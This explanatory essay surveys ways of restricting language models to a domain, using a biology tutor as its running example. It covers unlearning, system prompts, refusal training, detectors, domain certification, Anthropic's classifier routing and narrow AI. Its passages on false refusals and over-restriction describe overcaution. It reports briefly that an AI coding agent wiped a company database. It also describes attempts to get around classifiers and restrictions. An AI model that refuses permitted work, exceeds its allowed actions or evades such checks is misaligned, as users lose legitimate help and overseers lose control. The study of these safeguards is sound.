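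The number of retraining steps is a poor measure of security, because one step may use 16 examples or thousands, and may change the weights a little or a lot. A fairer comparison would give every method the same data and computation, let outsiders choose how to retrain, and include a model of the same size trained on filtered data. Casper and Mindermann still regard careful selection of training data as the state of the art for models with public weights. If the tutor's makers keep the weights private and don't let customers fine-tune the model, RMU may be enough. If they publish the weights, they should assume that someone can restore the medical knowledge with far less training than it took to teach.

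## Restricting a capable model to its intended domain when it is used

A company that keeps its model's weights private can leave the medical knowledge in the model and control which questions the system answers. It can tell the model to decline certain questions, train it to decline them, or put a separate check on the questions or the answers. Unlike filtering, unlearning or serving a version with its medical module removed, these methods don't change what the model is able to do, so they give no protection once someone else has the weights. However, the company can sell the same model to doctors without the restriction, and can often change which questions it restricts without retraining the model.

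### Telling the model what to decline

The easiest restriction to apply is a system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote prompts for 21 assistants with a single job each, such as helping a bank's customers. They asked each assistant 50 questions within its job and 3,351 exam questions on other subjects. They also tried adding a reminder after each question to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table gives results for questions in English.

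| Model | Answered in-domain | Declined off-topic | Answered in-domain, with reminder | Declined off-topic, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 56.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73.7% | 94.2% | 37.1% | 97.4% |

The reminder fixed Llama's problem but made Gemma decline nearly two-thirds of the questions it was meant to answer. A developer who measured only the off-topic questions would have counted both results as improvements. Newer models probably follow such prompts better, though size and price still mattered in 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 declined 95.1% of off-topic questions, while the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku declined only 7.9%. Most of the models declined far less often when the researchers disguised the off-topic questions as part of the assistant's job.

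### Training the model to decline

In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, an early comparison of methods, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) restricted a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to six kinds of language task, such as summarising articles. The unwanted examples in training were all mathematics and programming. They then tested the model on new examples of the permitted and unwanted tasks, and on tasks from neither group.

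| Method | Wanted tasks declined | Mathematics and programming declined | Other unwanted tasks declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Preference training uses a better and a worse answer to each request. Circuit Breakers keeps the model's activations on wanted requests unchanged and pushes those on unwanted requests at right angles to their original direction, which makes the output on unwanted requests incoherent. The method resembles RMU, an unlearning method, so it is a borderline case of restriction at use. The probe is a small classifier that uses the unchanged model's activations to determine whether the model may answer.

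Fine-tuning taught the model to decline mathematics and programming, but the model declined unfamiliar tasks less often than it had before fine-tuning with the same system prompt. This is another case of underspecification, because the examples didn't show whether to decline anything else. Fine-tuning worked much better with more varied examples of unwanted requests. The probe's refusals generalised most widely, but it also rejected almost a fifth of legitimate requests. Results varied a lot between tasks, so the exact ranking of the methods matters less than this trade-off.

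The tutor's makers face a harder problem, because the questions they want to decline resemble the ones they want to answer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a model trained only to refuse harmful political prompts. Its unsafe behaviour on broader tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but its false refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound risky, rose from 2% to 74%.

Adding examples from just inside the boundary reduced refusals of harmless prompts from 32.9% to 4.2% on a held-out test of over 1,500 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. Refusals of the harmful prompts also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%. For the tutor, such a pair might be "How does insulin lower blood sugar?" with an answer and "How much insulin should I take?" with a refusal.

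A company with few examples might do better to steer a model's activations than to fine-tune it. *Steering to Say No* (2026) tested models that read both images and text, and found that steering made them refuse more out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning on 200 examples did in 41 of 48 settings. But steering can also make a model refuse questions it should answer. When Lei and colleagues steered a small Mistral model that scheduled medical appointments, it declined all off-topic questions, up from 86%, but answered only 65% of legitimate ones, down from 77%.

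### Detecting off-topic questions from the model's activations

A company that wants to screen questions has plenty of examples from its own domain but can't collect examples of everything else. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built a detector that needs only in-domain examples and leaves the language model unchanged. Like Rathi and Radford, who used sparse autoencoders to label medical tokens, they used them to break the activations at each layer of Google's Gemma 2 into about 16,000 features.

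For each text, they drop the features that are common in all kinds of text and keep the ten strongest of the rest at each layer. They then estimate how often one feature follows another from layer to layer:

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) counts the in-domain texts in which feature i is active at one layer and feature j at the next. N(i) is the total of these counts for feature i, D is the number of features, and α is a small number that keeps the probability of unseen pairs above zero. The score of a new text is the average of −ln p(j | i) over its pairs of active features. A familiar pair with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.3, and a strange one with a probability of 0.0001 contributes 9.2.

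Shaheen and Mendelson compared this score with a likelihood ratio, which measures how a text's probability differs between the original model and a copy fine-tuned on the domain. The table shows how many legitimate texts each detector flags for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma when its threshold is set to catch 95% of out-of-domain texts.

| Intended domain | Out-of-domain texts | Layer features | Likelihood ratio |
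|---|---|---|---|
| One of four news topics | The other three topics | 3–51% | 67–80% |
| Posts from online discussion groups | Film reviews | 62% | 0.7% |
| 150 kinds of request to an assistant | Other requests | 83% | 56% |

The layer features were better at separating news topics written in the same style, which is closer to the tutor's problem, but much worse at separating discussion posts from film reviews. They did worst at separating the 150 kinds of request. Shaheen and Mendelson think these requests are too finely divided for the features to tell apart. The error fell to 48% with a 9-billion-parameter model. Some errors come from the labels. A detector trained on business news accepted a science and technology article about a computer maker's quarterly loss, which most readers would also call business news.

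Even the lowest error rate in the table could annoy a lot of students. Suppose 2% of the questions to the tutor are medical. A detector that catches 95% of the medical questions and wrongly flags 3% of the rest would block 1,900 medical questions and 2,940 legitimate ones out of every 100,000 asked.

### Domain certification

A detector's measured error rate says little about a prompt that someone has designed to fool it. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a limit that holds for every possible prompt. They call a system M domain-certified at level ε if

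M(y | x) ≤ ε for every prompt x and every forbidden answer y

Here M(y | x) is the probability that the system returns exactly the answer y to the prompt x. The forbidden answers are those outside the domain that could do harm or that someone might want to extract. Gibberish is also outside the domain, but a company can leave it out of the forbidden set.

Their method, VALID, combines a capable general model L with a much smaller guide model G. They train the guide from scratch on in-domain text, so it gives a very low probability to text on other subjects. The guide sees only the finished answer and never the user's prompt. The system then works as follows:

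1. The general model writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. The system returns the answer if log₂(L(y | x) / G(y)) ≤ kN.
3. Otherwise the general model tries again. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

The number k sets how strict the check is. The limit grows with N because the general model usually gives each token a higher probability than the guide does, even in a good answer, and these differences add up.

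The guarantee follows from the acceptance rule. Take any prompt and any answer y. If the system rejects y for that prompt, the probability of returning it is zero. If the system accepts y, the rule can be rearranged to

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · G(y)

The left side is the probability that the general model writes y in one attempt. Either way, then, the probability of returning y in one attempt is at most the right side. Over T attempts, these probabilities add up to at most T times as much:

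M(y | x) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The prompt x does not appear on the right, so the limit is the same for an innocent question and for the cleverest attack.

Suppose the tutor uses k = 2 and T = 1, and the general model writes two answers of ten tokens each. The per-token probabilities come from an illustration by Emde and colleagues.

| | Answer about chlorophyll | Answer about a drug dose |
|---|---|---|
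| General model's probability per token | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Guide's probability per token | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| log₂ of the ratio, per token | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Decision | Return | Reject |
| Limit for the whole answer | 0.2¹⁰, about 1 in 10 million | 0.04¹⁰, about 1 in 100 trillion |

The general model writes the chlorophyll answer with a probability of 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion, already below the limit. To get the dose past the check, a user would have to find a prompt that makes the general model *less* likely to write it, with an average probability of at most 0.04 per token. The system would then accept the dose but hardly ever produce it.

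#### What the guarantee leaves out

The limit applies to one exact string of words, and there are countless ways to state a dose. If a trillion wordings each had a limit of 1 in 100 trillion, the limit for all of them together would be 1%. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this total. They suggest that a company that receives ten requests per second and can tolerate one bad response a year should aim for an ε of about 10⁻⁹. That is low enough for a single forbidden answer, but the combined limit for a thousand of them would be a thousand times as high. In practice, they calculate ε from a sample of forbidden answers, so an answer outside the sample may have a higher limit.

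An answer can also be in-domain and wrong. "The kidneys produce bile" resembles the sentences in a biology textbook, and Emde and colleagues accept that a small guide may not distinguish between similar sentences with opposite meanings. The check also ignores the prompt. In their example, "Once a year" is a fine answer from a tax assistant to a question about tax returns, but the check might also accept it when someone asks how often to shower. They suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer.

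#### How much the restriction costs

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the system wrongly rejected 10% of in-domain texts. In all three tests, 95% of the out-of-domain texts then had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰.

For the medical test, the general model was Llama-3-8B and the guide had 184 million parameters. Guaranteeing an ε of 10⁻⁵ on the sample meant rejecting 15% of legitimate answers. On PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, the score fell from 73.4% without the restriction to 66.7% at 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. A question counted as correct only if Llama chose the right option and the check accepted the benchmark's own written answer. Allowing five attempts roughly halved the rate of false rejections at all but the strictest settings, while raising the limit only fivefold.

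These results are less relevant to the tutor than they seem. The forbidden answers came from a general collection of questions, but the researchers had removed subjects close to medicine, including genes, digestion and the immune system. The experiment therefore shows that the check can separate medicine from geography, but it did not test whether the check can separate medicine from biology.

### A small specialist or a restricted generalist

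A small specialist model like the guide already stays within its domain, so a company might prefer to sell one instead of a general model. Emde and colleagues compared a specialist with a generalist on an artificial task, in which a model reads a list of numbers and a code letter and must, for example, sort the list. A specialist trained only on sorting numbers produced valid sequences 60–67% of the time, depending on how much of the sequence it received. A generalist trained on four operations, with both numbers and letters, did so 91–93% of the time.

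The generalist's scores were measured without any restriction. It would stay ahead of the specialist unless the check rejected more than about a quarter of its correct answers. But the generalist was also a larger network, with six layers instead of three, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its lead came from broader training.

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compares models on the more practical task of working out what a user wants from an app. RoBERTa, a small older model fine-tuned for one app, correctly identified 96.8% of that app's requests. Claude, with only a list of the app's functions in its prompt, managed about 94%. On a second app, Claude did equally well and RoBERTa scored 0%, because it could answer only with labels from the first. On a separate test, the two were about equally accurate on in-scope requests, but Claude recognised 85.6% of out-of-scope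 requests and RoBERTa 58.1%. A narrow model can therefore be slightly more accurate within its domain but worse at recognising requests outside it.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used restriction at a much larger scale when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Unlike the tutor, which should answer only within one domain, Fable 5 should answer nearly everything except requests in a few dangerous domains. When separate classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to distil the model, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic also offers selected users Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted.

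In Anthropic's own tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the classifiers and found none, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release the model sooner. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, but some uses were affected much more than others. At launch, the system blocked almost all biology questions, so a biology tutor built on Fable 5 would have relied on Opus 4.8 for most of its answers. The tutor's developer would also have had to set up the switch, because Anthropic told companies using the model through its API to do this themselves.

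In August the company retrained its biology classifier on more detailed rules about what to allow. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now usually reach Fable 5, while virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a newer substitute, Opus 5. The classifier still has a safety margin, so it blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. The 95% and 85% figures are both based on all switches, justified or not, so they don't measure how many harmless requests the system catches.

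Some of the remaining errors would be hard for a user to predict. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a student who uploads a chapter on snake venom might trigger a switch with a harmless question. The page also says that people who work in cybersecurity should expect frequent switches. Users still lose less when a weaker model answers than when they get a refusal. Anthropic has since applied a similar arrangement to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

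The switching also makes the model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, several independent organisations could not test Fable 5 fully because the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. When prompts are passed on, a benchmark score may reflect the performance of both models.

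## Does control cost general capability?

Switching harmless biology questions to a weaker model made Claude Fable 5 less useful to biologists, but the underlying model kept all its abilities. Methods that change what a model learns could do more lasting damage. A sceptic might argue as follows:

1. General capability consists in carrying what is learned into new domains.
2. Wanted and unwanted transfer run through the same machinery inside the network.
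3. A training method cannot weaken one without weakening the other.
4. Control therefore costs general capability.

The conclusion matters if removing medical knowledge from a tutor also makes it worse at biology, or at reasoning and explaining in general. If the tutor only gets worse at medicine, the conclusion is trivial, because its makers wanted that.

### General capability as transfer

A model that could only repeat answers from its training data would not be generally capable. Transfer also seems to matter a great deal in recent commercial models. Anthropic deliberately did not train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but it still improved substantially at them, which *Introducing Claude Opus 5* attributes to the model's greater general capability. Finding a security flaw involves reading code closely and working out how it handles unexpected input, so a better programmer will probably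 be better at this too.

But a model can also become good at many things by learning them separately, as a person can learn chess and Spanish without either helping the other. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) leaves open which description fits today's models better. If a model's generality comes from many circuits, each specific to one kind of task, developers should in principle be able to transfer the circuits for one domain into a smaller specialist. If it comes from a single unified algorithm, it may be hard to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

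The answer could easily differ between kinds of capability. Drug doses look like facts that a model has to learn one by one, whereas finding security flaws seems to draw on general programming skill. The premise is therefore only partly right, and the argument is weakest for capabilities that consist mostly of facts.

### Whether skills share the same machinery

Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial puzzle to study how skills depend on each other. Each input is a string of 0s and 1s. The first few are control bits, which determine the task, and the rest are task bits. Each control bit has its own fixed set of task bits. When one control bit is on, the network must work out whether its set contains an odd or even number of 1s. When several are on, the network must do this for the total number of 1s across their sets.

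Suppose control bit A is responsible for four task bits that read 1, 0, 1, 1, and control bit B for four that read 0, 1, 0, 0. The answer is "odd" if only A is on (three 1s) or only B is on (one 1), and "even" if both are on (four 1s). Nobody tells the network which task bits belong to which control bit, so it has to learn this from examples.

The main experiment used four control bits, each responsible for four of the 64 task bits. The researchers wanted the networks to learn the combined task, in which all four control bits are on. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the combined task and the four simple ones, and 27 of them learned the combined task within 2 billion examples, most of these within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the combined task alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples.

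This is probably because a network that can already do the simple tasks only has to combine four answers. One that can't do them has to find the right 16 bits out of 64, and a partly correct selection is no better than guessing, so training has little to build on. Networks with a second hidden layer, which could combine answers from the first, learned the task much faster. But 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned it from the mixture, so broad training must also help in some other way.

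This is clear evidence that a narrow skill can require broader training data. However, the extra data covered only the parts of the target skill. By analogy, the biology tutor may need some chemistry, but the experiment gives no reason to think it needs to know how doctors choose a dose. Michaud and colleagues also call the puzzle "fairly contrived" and point out that developers can train self-driving cars without a broad collection of text.

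#### Deleting one skill and keeping another

The researchers then trained networks on two unrelated families of these tasks, each with three simple tasks and one that combined them. They tried to keep one combined task and remove the other by pruning, or deleting parts of a network. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons whose removal changed it least.

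Accuracy on the wanted task fell quickly. Another 1,000 training steps on that task often restored it. That is too few steps to learn the task from scratch, so part of the mechanism must have survived. But even after the researchers had pruned as much as the wanted task could withstand, they could often recover some of the unwanted skill too, which suggests the two skills were entangled even though neither helped with the other.

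The degree of entanglement varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random seed, and in some of them pruning removed the unwanted skill robustly. The overlap therefore can't be a necessary consequence of the tasks themselves. Ordinary training simply gives a network no incentive to keep skills apart. Michaud and colleagues supplied one by training further on the wanted task with an added penalty:

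loss = loss on the wanted task + λ × sum over neurons of √(sum of the neuron's squared weights)

The penalty adds 5λ to the loss for a neuron with weights of 3 and 4. Ordinary weight decay pulls less on a neuron as its weights shrink, but this penalty pulls equally hard at any size, so neurons that contribute little tend to shrink almost to zero. After 10,000 steps with the penalty, the researchers could delete more neurons without losing the wanted skill, and they could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning.

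#### Pruning compared with training from scratch

Pruning also did well on more realistic tasks. In one experiment, the goal was to turn a network that reads all ten handwritten digits into small networks that read even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning needed less data to reach a given size than training from scratch or distilling the original network. Those two methods could not reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while pruned networks could be smaller.

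For language models, the narrow task was to predict Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B and briefly retrained it on Python, then compared it with networks trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama. At a given size, the pruned models needed much less data to reach the same loss. The researchers call this result tentative because they didn't tune the training settings for each size. The comparison also doesn't count the original training of Llama, so it applies to a company that already has a general model.

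One result from this experiment supports the sceptic's view. After moderate retraining, deleting random parts of Llama worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. Llama evidently has no easily identified group of Python neurons that a developer could keep while discarding everything else. Michaud and colleagues also did not test the digit or Python networks outside their narrow tasks, so we don't know what the pruned models lost, and a Llama pruned for Python might still retain some medical knowledge.

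Ordinary training therefore tends to produce shared machinery, but developers can change how much skills share. The penalty changed this in a toy network, and routed modules changed it in language models with up to 5 billion parameters during pretraining. Some sharing will remain, because a model uses the same grammar and much of the same reasoning whether it reads about viruses or volcanoes.

### Weakening one kind of transfer without the other

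Earlier results seem to disagree about whether training can be selective. The table compares four of them.

| Study | Result | What it measured | Stage | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Common settings hardly changed the slope between subjects | One propensity across several subjects | Fine-tuning | 14 billion parameters |
| Riché and colleagues | The best methods kept most of one trait and suppressed much of another | Pairs of traits, mostly propensities | Fine-tuning | 70 billion |
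| Rathi and Radford | Token filtering removed medicine with little loss elsewhere | Knowledge | Pretraining | 1.8 billion |
| Roland and colleagues | Removing a module affected mainly its own subject | Knowledge | Pretraining | 5 billion |

The two fine-tuning studies are compatible because Mukherjee and colleagues followed one trait from subject to subject, whereas Riché and colleagues tried to separate two traits in the same data. A method could keep a model from learning to give unsafe advice in any subject and still let its French spread, without changing the slope. The settings that Mukherjee and colleagues varied, such as weight decay, also restrain learning in general and aren't designed to distinguish good transfer from bad.

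The pretraining studies differ from both because they removed knowledge. As O'Brien and colleagues argued, knowledge is easier to withhold than a propensity, so success at removing medical knowledge gives little reason to expect the same success with a tendency to flatter.

The evidence conflicts more seriously on model size. In the pretraining studies, larger models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on that subject, which suggests that removal works better at scale. But Marosi and Antal found that general progress made missing skills easier to learn, and Opus 5 became much better at cybersecurity without training on it. These findings differ partly because the studies measured different things. Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, mainly compared a model with one trained on the subject, while a cybersecurity test measures whether a model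 can complete an attack. A larger model can fall further behind one trained on the subject and still become good enough to do damage.

That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because security skills may also depend more on general reasoning than medical facts do. A direct test would remove both from models of several sizes, including very large ones, and measure what the models can still do.

Training can be selective, since several methods suppressed an unwanted trait far more than a wanted one. But it is much harder to separate closely related subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a small model, for example, its performance fell much more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in general subjects. The tutor's makers should expect that removing medicine will also remove some physiology, but they have little reason to worry about its grammar or geography.

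### Attempts to hold back one capability in commercial models

Anthropic has tried to limit the cybersecurity skills of some of its models during training. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company wrote that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", ITPro reported. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi's review of the model's system card, Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cybersecurity.

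Successful selective reduction would look like this, with one capability staying level while the others improve. But the comparison can't show whether the reduction weakened other capabilities, because the two models differ in other ways. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the efforts to reduce that one capability. The copy might be better at programming, or no different.

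For the next two Opus models, Anthropic avoided training on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 reports that it was somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most cybersecurity tests when its safeguards were off. The increase from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was much larger. The figures below, all for models without safeguards, come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
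|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets on which the model made any progress | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets on which it reached the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits of Firefox in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits of Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding software flaws but clearly worse at turning them into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make software do what an attacker wants. Since Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 on many tests in other fields, its lack of cybersecurity training may have limited this one skill.

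However, Anthropic considers the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stronger overall, which could also explain the difference. The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. The model completed an attack on a simulated company in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking small, weakly secured networks that it had already entered.

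Anthropic reports in its system card for Mythos 5.1, an improved version of Mythos, that the model substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all cybersecurity tests. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, Opus 5.5 equalled or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the card. In its summary of these results, Anthropic doesn't say whether it had again avoided cybersecurity training. If it had, general improvement alone was enough to close the gap in two months.

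Avoiding this training does not seem to have weakened Opus 5 much, since it led all other models on Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering. But avoiding the training did not stop a dangerous capability from growing. To prevent that, Anthropic might have had to limit the model's programming ability, which customers pay for. The sceptic's argument is strongest in cases like this, where the unwanted capability grows out of a wanted one. Anthropic let the dangerous capability grow and restricted its use with classifiers, much as it had done when it released one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

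### Knowledge that serves both vaccines and weapons

Even if a training method could remove exactly the knowledge a developer specified and nothing else, the developer would still have to decide what to specify. A vaccine designer needs to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises, and so does someone who wants the virus to evade the immune system. A model that keeps this knowledge may help make a weapon, but removing the knowledge would also prevent the model from helping with the vaccine.

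This cost would remain even if a network stored each piece of knowledge in its own neurons, because the vaccine designer and the attacker would need the same knowledge. The problem also extends to tasks that seem harmless. Casper and Mindermann point out that people can split some harmful tasks into innocent steps, so a developer can't always find the harm in any single request. They expect that safe design "will always require some tradeoffs with genuinely useful capabilities", but think that a better understanding of which capabilities do harm in practice can reduce them.

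Cybersecurity is an example of how a company decides what to block. Fable 5's classifiers blocked attempts to find flaws in software. For Opus 5, Anthropic decided to allow searches for flaws in source code, the form programmers write, but still block searches in compiled programs, the form users receive. Defenders usually have the source code, which attackers often lack. The company acknowledges that some people examine compiled programs for innocent reasons, and it lifts some restrictions for security professionals it has vetted.

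The boundary therefore depends on a judgement about who is likely to ask and what they will do with the answer. A training method can't make that judgement, because the knowledge is the same whether the use is harmless or harmful. But the method can affect how easily a developer can revise the decision later. Anthropic could change the rule for source code by adjusting its classifiers, and a company with a removable biology module could make it available to vetted vaccine researchers. A company that had filtered the knowledge out before pretraining would have to train the model further to restore it.

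### The case for deliberately narrow systems

Some researchers would accept a loss of generality in exchange for safety. Casper and Mindermann write that AI systems are harder to control when they combine autonomy, generality and intelligence within a domain. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither general nor autonomous, and a robotic lawn mower has only autonomy. They argue that even a self-driving car better than any human driver would pose a negligible risk of escaping human control, because it could do little except drive.

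Developers can limit autonomy, generality and intelligence separately. They can limit autonomy by running an AI agent in a closed environment, so that its mistakes can't affect anything important, such as the company database that an AI coding agent wiped in July 2025. They can limit generality by using unlearning or filtering the training data. They can limit intelligence by using a weaker model when the task doesn't need a stronger one. Casper and Mindermann warn that methods for avoiding hazardous capabilities are not always reliable or competitive in practice.

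Michaud and colleagues add that narrow systems may be easier to understand and verify. They also suggest that acting independently in the world takes a wide range of skills, so people might stay more firmly in control with a collection of narrow tools than with one general agent.

Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, make a stronger claim, that narrowness can improve performance. They take the word "monotropic" from a theory of autism, in which attention concentrates on a few interests. A monotropic language model, in their definition, meets four conditions:

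- Its developers deliberately restrict its training to one domain.
- They optimise it for that domain and accept failure elsewhere.
- Its training data come from validated physical, mathematical or logical models.
- It behaves predictably within the domain and is openly incompetent outside it.

They conjecture that for a fixed computing budget B, a model's reliability R and the range of domains it covers, C, obey a limit:

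R × C ≤ f(B)

f(B) grows with the budget. If f(B) were 50 and C counted subjects, a model that covered 100 subjects could reliably answer at most half its questions, while one that covered 50 could answer all of them. Leitão Filho and colleagues have not proved this limit. Their related claim that specialists outperform generalists of the same size assumes that domains are largely independent. The puzzle experiments show how that assumption can fail, since networks trained only on the narrow task never learned it, while most of those trained on a broader mixture did.

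Their demonstration is Mini-Enedina, a model with 37.5 million parameters that analyses how beams bend under a load. It reached a perplexity of 1.08, meaning it gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 0.93, and all its outputs were structurally valid. These figures measure how predictable and well-formed the output is, so they are only indirect evidence that the engineering is right. The model learned from data generated by validated simulations. This approach suits domains where reliable software already exists, but no such software can generate a whole biology course for the tutor.

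The usual reply is that users and developers prefer general systems. The models developers build are evidence that developers do. As Michaud and colleagues observe, the best models at mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and cooking, and companies that want a specialised model usually fine-tune a general one. A single model can serve many purposes, which spreads the cost of training it. The success of general products is weaker evidence of what users prefer, because they have rarely had the choice of an equally good specialised model.

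Many users also don't need the most intelligent model. Casper and Mindermann note that people often ask chatbots for simple facts, summaries or ideas. But these requests can be about anything, so these users might prefer a limit on intelligence to one on generality. The tutor's students are a better market for a narrow system because they ask about one subject. Even so, the tutor has to understand badly worded questions and guess what a student has misunderstood. Its makers would probably get those skills most cheaply from a general model, and would then have to restrict or remove the medical knowledge that came with them.
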